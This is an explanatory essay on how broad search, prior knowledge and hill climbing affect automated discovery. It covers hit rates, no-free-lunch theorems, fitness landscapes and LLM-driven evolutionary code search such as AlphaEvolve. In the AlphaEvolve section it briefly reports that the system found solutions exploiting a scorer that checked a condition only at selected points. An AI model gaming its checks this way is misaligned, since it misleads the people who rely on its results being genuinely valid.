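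Closer checking usually lowers such numbers. *CodeScientist* returned 19 discoveries in its main experiments, but only 6 were judged at least minimally sound and new after outside review, code review and attempts at replication. *DeepScientist* used a stricter-sounding standard, counting an idea as a success if it beat the best published method, but the gain could still be small. Its best method for speeding up a language model was only 1.9 percent faster. Three human reviewers gave the system's five papers an average rating of 5.00, about the same as the average submission to a leading machine-learning conference.

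Leaving early failures out of the denominator causes the biggest distortion. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* cites two industry figures for the success rate of new medicines: 12 percent of the candidates that enter human trials, and one or two of every 10,000 substances that chemists synthesize. The second rate is at least 600 times lower because it also counts the substances that chemists rejected or that failed in laboratory tests or animal studies. For a 95 percent chance of at least one approval, a company needs 24 candidates at the 12 percent rate, or about 30,000 substances at a rate of one in 10,000.

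Most published hit rates, like the 12 percent figure, were measured after someone's judgement had removed the weakest ideas. Companies run A/B tests on changes they find promising, and Claude's protein designs came from a 16,000-word set of instructions containing an expert's working knowledge. Putting such a rate into the formula shows only how many attempts a search needs with the help of that judgement.

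A laboratory that hopes to do without taste needs to know the hit rate for unfiltered ideas, which is much harder to find. The *CodeScientist* pilot comes close to measuring it, with 2 successes in 100. With a count that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 percent, so a 95 percent chance of at least one success might take about 40 attempts or more than 1,000.

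## Why search needs prior knowledge of the problem

A language model trained on a great deal of computer science wrote the 100 ideas in the *CodeScientist* pilot, so they weren't random even though nobody filtered them. A search with no judgement would pick candidates at random, and for most research problems its hit rate would be so low that no feasible number of attempts could make up for it.

### How many candidates there are

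A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 main kinds. A rather small protein of 100 amino acids has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>130</sup>. According to *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts*, a collection of proteins with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> different sequences, or about one in every 4 × 10<sup>82</sup> of the possible sequences. A search for short computer programs faces a similar problem, since the 95 printable characters can form about 6 × 10<sup>197</sup> strings of 100 characters, and almost none of them would run.

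Evolution has still found working proteins, though it has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. *Percolation in protein sequence space* estimates that it tried up to 10<sup>43</sup> in four billion years. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* credits the biologist John Maynard Smith with the usual explanation, that working proteins lie close to other working proteins. An engineer can therefore start from a protein that does the job badly and test small changes to it, though this can get stuck. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored*, argue that the raw count of possible sequences is misleading. They say amino acids fall into a smaller number of functionally distinct classes, so life may already have explored all the functional possibilities. On either account, the search worked because the structure of the space made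 it manageable.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Their setting has a finite set of candidates and a finite set of values. An objective function gives each candidate a value, such as how strongly a protein binds. A search method tests a candidate, learns its value, and uses all the values so far to pick the next one. It never tests the same candidate twice. For any two methods a and b,

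Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, N, a) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(d | f, N, b)

Here f runs over every possible objective function, N is the number of tests, and d is the sequence of values that the tests return. Both methods produce each sequence equally often, so any measure of success based on those values has the same average for both. Averaged over all these functions, then, no method beats random search, and a method that always moves toward better candidates finds the best one no sooner than a method that always moves toward worse ones.

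Three candidates are enough to see why. Suppose A, B and C can each have the value 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objective functions. A searcher can test two candidates and hopes to find a 1. If she tests A and B, she fails only when both are 0, which happens in two of the eight functions. Testing A and C works equally well. She could also test A and use the result to choose between B and C, but this doesn't help, because A's value gives no information about the others. If A is 0, B is 1 in two of the four remaining functions, and C is also 1 in two of them.

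Now suppose A and B are so alike that they always have the same value. Testing both would waste a test, so she should test A and C.

| What is true of the problem | Possible functions | Testing A and B finds a 1 | Testing A and C finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is possible | 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| A and B are always equal | 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| A and B always differ | 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

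Testing A and C gains one success if A and B are equal and loses one if they differ. In general, a method that beats random search on some problems does worse than random search on the rest, by the same total amount.

### When the theorem applies

One objection to the no-free-lunch theorem is that it averages over all possible problems, and nobody faces all of them. Most possible functions are "unnatural" and would never arise in practice, according to *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019). For example, two proteins that differ by one amino acid usually behave somewhat alike, but their values would be unrelated in a typical function among those the theorem averages over.

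Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all methods tie on a finite set of functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation and every function in it is equally likely. A set is closed under permutation if reshuffling the values among the candidates in any of its functions always gives a function in the set. The three functions in which exactly one of A, B and C is 1 form such a set. The four functions in which A and B are equal do not, because swapping the values of B and C can make A and B differ.

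Closed sets are rare. The eight functions in the example can form 255 non-empty sets, of which 15 are closed. With four candidates, 31 of the 65,535 sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint conclude that real classes of problems are unlikely to be closed under permutation, so some method beats random search on almost any of them.

Wolpert and Macready accept that real problems have structure, but reply that structure justifies a method only if the searcher knows the structure and chooses the method to fit it. In the example, knowing that A and B are related somehow doesn't help, because the best choice depends on whether they are equal or different. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the same point about probabilities. Unless you can argue that your problems are the kind your favorite method suits, you have no formal reason to expect it to do well.

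### Whether a preference for simple answers is enough

Perhaps it is enough, for every problem, to assume that the world is simpler than chance would make it. Mathematicians measure the simplicity of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can produce a million ones in a row, whereas the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a much longer one.

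In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) applied this to prediction. If every pattern is equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. They proved that if simple patterns are more likely, some method does better than guessing, but they call this result extremely weak.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real datasets are much more compressible than random ones, and that language models give simple sequences a higher probability even before training. Networks designed for images could also learn to predict airline delays from tables of data. A general preference for simplicity can evidently help a learner in very different subjects.

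A preference for simplicity helps much less with search. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) proved that some methods beat others if simple objective functions are more likely, but that the advantage is limited. The limit comes from needle-in-a-haystack problems, where one candidate has the value 1 and all the rest have 0. These problems are simple to describe, because the needle's position is enough to specify one. But each failed test rules out only one candidate, so the searcher has to test about half of them on average. A preference for simplicity gives these problems enough weight that the expected number of tests grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the method. Everitt and colleagues warn that the constant in this result may be tiny, so we can conclude little from it about any practical search.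 Still, the result suggests that a searcher needs to know something more specific than that the answer is probably simple.

### What a language model brings to a search

A searcher's assumptions about where good solutions lie, before it has tested any, are called its prior. Training on the scientific literature gives a language model many specific assumptions of this kind, such as which learning rates tend to ruin a training run.

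*A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan et al., 2026) measured how much this prior knowledge helps. The researchers gave AI agents a limited number of tests on problems such as tuning a database or laying out a chip. They scored each search by combining its final result with its best result so far, averaged over the run, so that better searches scored higher. On six practical tasks, agents averaged 0.465 when the researchers hid what the task and its variables were, and 0.595 when they revealed it. Further background knowledge lowered the average slightly, to 0.569, because it helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

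The researchers also built artificial problems with twelve variables, only four of which mattered. Agents scored 0.685 without hints and 0.872 when told which four variables mattered and how the function behaved around them. When the researchers named the wrong variables, the score fell to 0.682, about the same as without hints.

In molecule design, the agents scored 0.840 and random search scored 0.127. The gap is probably larger than general chemical knowledge alone would produce, because the tasks came from GuacaMol, a benchmark published in 2019, and the model may have learned from its training data what scores well on it.

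A prior can also be too weak or too narrow. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe et al., 2026) compared methods for tuning 14 settings of a program that trains a small language model, with 24 hours of machine time for each method. The best standard optimizer, which has no knowledge of machine learning, reduced the prediction error from 0.991 to 0.977, and random search reduced it to 0.987. Three methods that relied on a mid-sized language model ended between 0.986 and 0.990, and two of them did worse than random search. One of the three stayed so close to the original settings that it hardly improved on them. The other two ran out of memory in 48 and 61 percent of their trials, although they could see which earlier trials had failed this way.

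When Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, could edit the program's code freely, it roughly tied with the best standard optimizer. The best result, 0.974, came from letting Opus override a standard optimizer's proposals on 30 percent of the trials. This combined the model's knowledge of the subject with the optimizer's better tracking of the results.

Chen, Tan and colleagues found a similar division of labor. TuRBO, a standard optimizer, scored 0.475 by itself. It scored 0.570 when it took over a search that an agent had started, almost the same as the 0.569 the agent scored when it ran the whole search. On these tasks, the agent's knowledge mattered mostly for getting the search to a good region.

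### Whether this vindicates breadth

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that a broad search beats blind search only when its assumptions suit the problem, not that trying many things fails. Anthropic's nine parallel agents had many such assumptions. They proposed methods that made sense given decades of machine-learning research, so "brute force" describes their search poorly. In the formula for the chance of at least one success, the model's training raised the hit rate p from practically zero to a usable level, and only then did increasing the number of attempts, N, help.

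A laboratory still gains from this, because it may no longer need a person with good taste to write the proposals. The model has absorbed some of the judgement in thousands of researchers' papers, and copying that judgement costs almost nothing. A proposer with moderate taste and a thousand tests may well do better than one with excellent taste and only ten. But the search still depends on judgement, which now comes from the model that writes the proposals.

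If this is right, AI search should do best where the literature is roughly right about where to look. The August study fits this, since its agents mostly refined published techniques. Where a whole field shares a mistake, the model will probably share it, and a thousand copies will search the same wrong places. The theorem guarantees that such problems exist for any method, but not that they are common or important. Experts can correct some of this by putting correct hints in the prompt.

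### Trading training against search

If better judgement and more search can replace each other, it should be possible to measure how much of one makes up for less of the other. Jones (2021) measured this for Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of a board, in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. He used AlphaZero, a method that trains a neural network by having it play against itself. During a game, the network estimates which moves look promising and a search program explores where they lead. Training improves these estimates, which play a role similar to taste, while a larger search examines more possibilities.

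On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training computation let the program match its earlier strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until it was hardly searching at all. At that rate, cutting the search to one five-hundredth takes about 200 times as much training. Because the search is repeated in every game, training a better network once saves computation overall if the program will play often.

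Jones also noticed that a player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the games. The same would happen if that player drew twice as many random numbers as its opponent and the highest number won, as in best-of-N. He acknowledges that the similarity may be a coincidence.

For language models, the trade-off between computation in training and computation while answering depends on the kind of training. In late 2025, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared published charts for OpenAI's reasoning models in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much computation while answering takes 10,000 times as much of this training. With ordinary training on text, 100 times as much training matches the gain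 from roughly 1,000 times as much computation while answering. Ord cites Jones, among others, for that last figure, but Jones's own rate would give about 225 times.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning rests on a few points from charts without numbers on one axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, however much computation they used while answering. An exchange rate has no meaning for those tasks.

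In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted their predictions to 106 small models and found that, for a developer who plans to rely on many attempts, the best choice is a much smaller model trained on much more text than the usual rule recommends. A model half the size can make twice as many attempts for the same computation, but the best small model is still one with a lot of training. They count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes that someone can recognize the correct one.

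More attempts can replace training only if the model sometimes produces the right answer already. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school math problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved all 29. On these problems, training had only made the model more likely to give answers it could already find.

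*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that targets problems a model rarely or never solves in many attempts. The researchers gave the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, then used reinforcement learning to reinforce what it had learned. The trained model solved more problems than the original even when both had 256 attempts, so the training added something that the extra attempts did not.

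## When step-by-step improvement gets stuck

In hill climbing, a searcher tests small changes to a solution and keeps the ones that help. Protein engineers often work this way, and Anthropic's agents mostly did too in August. Hill climbing usually takes far fewer tests than random search, but it can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. Whether more searchers would help depends on why the first one stopped.

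### Fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape maps each possible solution to its quality, with similar solutions placed near one another. The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932 to describe evolution, and he worried that species could get stuck. He wrote that on a landscape with many peaks, "selection will easily carry the species to the nearest peak", while innumerable higher peaks lie elsewhere (quoted in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, 2023).

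Suppose a researcher training a small language model must decide whether to filter out spam, whether to repeat the text in rare languages, and whether to raise the learning rate. These three yes-or-no decisions give eight possible recipes. Two recipes are neighbors if they differ in exactly one decision. She tests all three neighbors of her current recipe, moves to the best one if it scores higher than her current recipe, and repeats. The scores below are invented.

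| Recipe | Score | Where a climb from this recipe ends |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 50 | Filter only (60) |
| Filter only | 60 | Filter only (60) |
| Repeat only | 45 | Repeat and raise (80) |
| Raise only | 40 | Repeat and raise (80) |
| Filter and repeat | 55 | Repeat and raise (80) |
| Filter and raise | 52 | Repeat and raise (80) |
| Repeat and raise | 80 | Repeat and raise (80) |
| All three | 70 | Repeat and raise (80) |

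If she starts with none of the three, she adds the spam filter, gains 10 points and stops at a local optimum, where any further single change lowers the score. To reach 80 from there, she would first have to accept a 5-point loss.

A peak's basin of attraction is the set of recipes from which a climb ends at that peak. Two recipes lead to the peak at 60 and six lead to the peak at 80, so a climb from a random recipe misses the best peak a quarter of the time. Three such climbs all miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. The formula for at least one success applies again here, with the best peak's share of the starting points as the hit rate p.

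### The NK model

The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators devised the NK model to study landscapes with different numbers of peaks. A solution has N parts, each on or off. Each part contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The quality of the solution is the average of these contributions.

When K is 0, each part has a best state regardless of the others, so there is only one peak. About half the parts of a random solution are already right, so a climb from there takes N/2 steps on average.

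When K is N − 1, changing one part redraws every part's contribution, so the qualities of neighboring solutions are unrelated. A solution is a local optimum if it beats all N of its neighbors. The solution and its neighbors are equally likely to be the best of the N + 1, so the chance that it is a local optimum is 1/(N + 1). There are 2<sup>N</sup> solutions, so the expected number of local optima is 2<sup>N</sup>/(N + 1), or about 50,000 with 20 parts. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) credits this formula to Kauffman and others.

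Climbs on such a landscape are short because each step up roughly halves the number of better neighbors. They also tend to end at mediocre solutions. Random solutions average 0.5 in quality, while local optima average about 0.62 with 20 parts and only 0.57 with 100. Kauffman called this decline the "complexity catastrophe", and according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, it occurs unless K stays small as N grows.

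Restarts also get less effective as K rises. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) reports that higher peaks have wider basins, which makes them easier to find, but that the best peak still becomes harder to reach as the number of peaks increases.

### Many climbs from random starting points

Restarting is best-of-N applied to whole climbs. *Iterated Local Search*, by Lourenço, Martin and Stützle, tests restarting on the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The paper compares it with a method that makes a small random change to the best tour found so far, climbs again from there, and keeps the result if it is shorter. Each method had two minutes of computing time.

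With 100 cities, both methods found the shortest tour. With 1,002 cities, restarts produced tours averaging 2.72 percent longer than the shortest, and changing the best tour produced tours averaging 0.14 percent longer. With 5,915 cities, the averages were 6.90 and 0.66 percent.

Speed explains part of this difference. A slightly altered tour needs little repair, so on the 1,002-city problem the second method completed almost 18,000 climbs in the time restarts took to complete 910. But Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022), in *Curse of Scale-Freeness*, compared progress by number of climbs and still found a gap. On five problems with more than 10,000 cities, the best tour after a million restarts was still more than 1 percent too long, while methods that altered the best tour reduced the excess to below 0.5 percent.

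If a tour has ten separate regions and a climb has an even chance of getting each one right, a restart gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. A searcher who keeps the good regions and redoes only the bad ones needs about two attempts per region, or 20 short climbs in total. As a problem gets larger, good luck in one region tends to cancel bad luck in another, so restarts give increasingly similar results and exceptional ones become very rare.

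Masuyama and colleagues also proved that the number of additional restarts needed to halve the remaining gap grows in proportion to the number already made. If it takes 900 more restarts after the first 100, it will take about 9,000 more after the first 1,000. In their experiments, progress from altering the best tour eventually slowed in a similar way, but at a much better solution.

Agents that never see one another's work are like restarts. Anthropic's agents shared their work, so they could also build on the best method so far, but this isn't always better than restarting. Lourenço and colleagues found that, on some problems of assigning facilities to locations, making small changes to the best solution did worse than restarts until they let the search sometimes accept a worse solution or start afresh.

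### When improvements lead the wrong way

In a deceptive problem, the steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution. The simplest example is a "trap function". With 20 switches, for instance, having all of them on scores 20, and any other setting scores 19 minus the number of switches that are on. Turning a switch off therefore raises the score almost everywhere, so step-by-step improvement ends with all of them off and a score of 19.

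A climb finds the best solution only if it starts with at least 19 switches on, which is true of 21 of the 1,048,576 possible starting points, or about one in 50,000. Restarting can make up for an unlucky starting point, but here a 95 percent chance of success takes about 150,000 restarts. Since each climb tests around 200 solutions, this would take about thirty times as many tests as trying every combination once.

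Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied deception with simulated robots in mazes. They used evolutionary search to develop small neural networks that steered the robots, repeatedly altering and recombining the better networks found so far. One version of the search scored each robot by its distance from the goal at the end of its run. The measure was reasonable, but the mazes had dead ends near the goal.

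Another version, called novelty search, ignored the goal except to check whether a robot had reached it and the search could stop. It rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, scoring each by the average distance between its final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. A third version selected robots at random.

| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
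|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 robots on average, while rewarding closeness needed 56,334. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than selecting at random. Testing more robots would probably not have helped, since each run could test 250,000 and the results hardly changed after the first 75,000.

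These results support trying things that look unpromising, but only within limits. In the maze without outer walls, robots could wander endlessly into empty space, and each new place counted as novel. Research has few such boundaries, and it is easy to produce experiments that are new but useless. Novelty search also needs someone to decide which differences count. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's final position, which is sensible for a maze, but choosing an equivalent for machine-learning methods would itself take some taste.

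A distant target causes a related problem. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that the more ambitious an objective is, the less a score based on it helps the searcher choose a direction. The extreme case is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, which *A Solution to the Challenge of Optimization on "Golf-Course"-Like Fitness Landscapes* compares to a golf course that is flat everywhere except at the hole.

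### Rugged landscapes that are easy to climb

Real landscapes may be easier to search step by step than these examples. Biologists have measured some, and Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) note in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* that the fully random model exaggerates how rugged those landscapes are.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) reported the best-known recent measurement in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They studied an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. By editing nine letters of the enzyme's gene, they set out to make all 4<sup>9</sup>, or 262,144, possible versions. For 99.7 percent of them, they measured how well bacteria carrying that version grew in the presence of the drug.

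The enzyme didn't work in 93 percent of the versions, so the researchers analyzed a connected region of 135,178 versions, made up of working ones and their neighbors. The region had 514 peaks, of which only 74 were high. In a million simulated climbs, 76.5 percent reached a high peak, in fewer than six mutations on average, compared with the 14 percent expected if climbs ended at random peaks. Half of the high peaks could be reached from at least 69 percent of all the versions, while the typical low peak could be reached from only 28 versions.

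Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, checked whether this was typical. Across six measured landscapes, the share of climbs that reached the top 14 percent of peaks ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 percent, compared with about 25 percent on fully random landscapes. They also corrected the claim that the enzyme's landscape had about as many peaks as a random one. It had 9 percent as many as the same landscape with its values shuffled, or 35 percent as many when they shuffled only the values of the versions that worked. So the enzyme's landscape was easy to climb partly because it wasn't very rugged.

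Even on the least favorable of the six landscapes, eight climbs from random starting points would have a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one high peak. Parallel exploration would work well there if any peak in the top 14 percent is good enough.

At most 15 positions vary in these landscapes, and larger landscapes may offer more ways around an obstacle. Many solutions can be equally good and form a connected network. A searcher can move through this network without losing quality, and each new solution has different neighbors, one of which may be better. *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality* (2011) reports that NK landscapes with more ties in quality have larger basins. Li and Zhang add that peaks that can't be reached when few positions vary often become reachable when very many do, so they are unsure how far their results apply to whole organisms.

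### Climbs that take too long

A landscape can also be hard to climb even if it has no traps. Kaznatcheev (2013) proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that some NK landscapes with K as low as 2 have starting points from which every uphill route is exponentially long. In 2019 he showed that evolution by one beneficial mutation at a time can take exponentially long even on a landscape with a single peak.

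Even a single peak can take a long time to reach, as an example with three switches shows. The sequence 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100 changes one switch at a time, and its settings score from 0 to 7 in that order. Every setting except the last has a better neighbor, so there is only one peak. A climber who starts from 000 and always takes the smallest improvement visits all eight settings, although flipping the first switch would have reached the top in one step. With 20 switches, the slow route takes more than a million steps. Always taking the largest improvement avoids the problem here, but that rule is also slow on some other landscapes.

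More climbers don't help much if nearly all of them face a long climb. Judgement about which improvement to take could help a great deal. But these landscapes are mathematical constructions, and they aren't evidence that researchers often face similar ones.

### Combining solutions and changing the moves

Parallel searches can do more than restarts if they exchange parts of their solutions. In the example of a tour with ten regions, seven independent tours together have a 92 percent chance of containing a good version of every region. A search that recombines them may need only seven tours, while restarts need about a thousand.

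Combining good solutions works only if their parts can be judged separately and still fit together. When every part affects every other, as in an NK landscape with K = N − 1, a mixture of two good solutions is usually no better than a random one. Lehman and Stanley describe methods that learn which parts interact and keep those together, but they learn this from the score, so a misleading score limits them too.

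A searcher can also change what counts as a small step. If the researcher with eight recipes could change two decisions at once, she would not get stuck at 60. She could add the repetition and the higher learning rate together to reach 70, then drop the filter to reach 80. *Getting higher on rugged landscapes* (2022) reports a similar effect in NK landscapes, where mutations that reverse a stretch of the genome (inversions) gave access to higher peaks.

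There are also more large moves than small ones. With twenty switches, there are 20 ways to change one, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three. Most of these changes are useless, so a searcher needs some idea of which to try. Evolutionary coding systems get such ideas from a language model, which can rewrite a whole section of a program in a way that makes sense.

### What anyone knows about research landscapes

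Nobody seems to have mapped a landscape of research ideas the way Papkou and colleagues mapped an enzyme. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* treats the set of possible experiments as a landscape, but notes that scientists typically know only a tiny fraction of it. The paper suggests that most landscapes are fairly rugged, and cites a simulation in which almost a third of the improved variants could be reached only through worse ones. Its evidence comes mainly from biology, so it is a weak guide to machine learning.

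In Anthropic's two experiments, different starting points helped the agents in April but not in August. The April result is what one would expect if different starting points lead to different peaks. In August, perhaps the landscape had a single broad peak, or perhaps copies of the same model tend to make the same moves wherever they start.

A laboratory can get some evidence about its own problem by starting a few separate searches from different ideas and comparing their final scores. If the scores differ widely, the starting point matters and more restarts will probably help. If the scores are about the same, the searches may have found the best available solution or all got stuck at the same worse one. More restarts are unlikely to show which happened, but testing the solutions on a second measure of success might.

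## What evolutionary search with language models has found

Researchers have tested evolutionary search with language models most thoroughly in mathematics, where a short program can often score a solution exactly. These searches have set several mathematical records since 2023, with fewer and fewer proposals needed from the model. In most of these searches, though, an expert had already turned the question into something a program could score.

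### How the search works

One standard test problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The search starts with a simple program that outputs a valid arrangement, such as 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid with a tiny one in a gap, which scores 2.541.

A language model receives the program and its score and writes a changed version, for example by letting the circles differ in size or adding a routine that nudges their centers. A scorer, usually code that a person wrote, runs the new program, checks that no circles overlap and adds up the radii. The system stores the program with its score, then picks a stored program as the next "parent" for the model to change. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, it returns the best arrangement found.

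*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that spreads its choice of parent programs more widely than hill climbing, which would always pick the best one. A program's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of times it has been a parent. If two programs score equally, the system is five times as likely to pick one that has never been a parent as one that has been a parent four times. When a new program closely resembles a stored one, the system uses a model to judge whether the difference is meaningful before testing the new program.

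A language model writes code far more slowly than a computer can adjust an arrangement, but searching among programs instead of arrangements favors the kind of structure that good solutions often have. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions as code, while countless mediocre ones may not.

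### From millions of samples to hundreds

This line of work began with FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in 2025, and ShinkaEvolve a few months later.

| System | Samples from the language model | What the model rewrites | Models used |
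|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | Millions | One function of up to 10–20 lines | Small ones; larger ones didn't help |
| AlphaEvolve | Thousands | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines | Benefits from the strongest available |
| ShinkaEvolve | 150 on circle packing | Marked sections of a program | Several, favoring those whose changes have helped most |

Part of this fall comes from using better models to propose candidates. These models waste fewer tries, so their judgement about the problem replaces some of the broad search that FunSearch needed.

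AlphaEvolve also gets more out of each sample. The model usually writes a program that searches for a solution instead of one that outputs a solution directly. The scorer gives that program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates. Ordinary code then does much of the exploration, using far less compute per candidate than the language model would.

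Georgiev and colleagues compared using a better model with making more tries. They ran AlphaEvolve on a problem about how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself, with either a strong model or a cheaper one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls, but if the calls were equally long, its total cost was still 7 to 15 times lower. It beat the published record for a few dollars.

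On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Its chance of success on each call may have been so low that no reasonable number of calls would have helped. Georgiev and colleagues also noticed that a mixture of models sometimes did better than the strong model alone. They suggest the weaker model's ideas were worse on average but more varied.

### What AlphaEvolve found and missed

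The same study, co-written by the mathematician Terence Tao, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, improved on several, and fell short on some. The researchers reported every problem, including those they tried only briefly, so the successes aren't hand-picked. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

One success was on the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to find the smallest set of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a new pattern in three dimensions that works for infinitely many grid sizes. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved that the pattern works, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. The improvement was small because it changed only the lower-order terms of the known bound.

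AlphaEvolve struggled when the score didn't reward partial progress. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score that counted touching cylinders would give no credit for near misses. The researchers instead used a score based on the distances between cylinders, which improves as they get closer, and the search went faster and further. They also had to close loopholes in the scoring. When the scorer checked a condition only at selected points, for instance, the system could find solutions that violated it between those points.

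Hints from people made a large difference. One problem was to build a Nikodym set, a relative of the Kakeya sets, that leaves out as many points as possible from a two-dimensional grid of q<sup>2</sup> points. Without help, AlphaEvolve left out a number of points that grows like q log q. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible, without saying how. AlphaEvolve almost immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the full number. For q around 10,000, the hint raised the number of omitted points from roughly 90,000 to a million, ignoring constant factors.

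Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem was using it. This is their impression rather than the result of a controlled comparison, but the Nikodym experiment supports it. They conclude that the system is best at finding results that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had the time to find, because each required the right combination of standard ideas. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight.

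### A test against plain sampling

These results don't show whether the evolutionary part of the search contributes much. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family.

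The first simple method, plain sampling, was best-of-N with the same prompt every time. The second, sequential sampling, generated 20 programs, showed the model three picked at random from those that had run without errors, and asked for 20 more. Better programs were therefore no more likely to be chosen. After ten rounds, the method started over.

| Problem | Better is | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
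|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
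| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two of the nine problems and tied it on two, while sequential sampling beat it on four and tied it on two. Sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts. The two sampling methods finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their work can run in parallel.

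Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so luck may explain some of the individual differences. It is less likely to explain the overall result, because they found much the same in other kinds of task. On ten programming contests that ask for good approximate solutions, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialized system on six, but plain sampling did so on only two. Showing the model earlier attempts evidently helps on some tasks, even without selecting the best ones.

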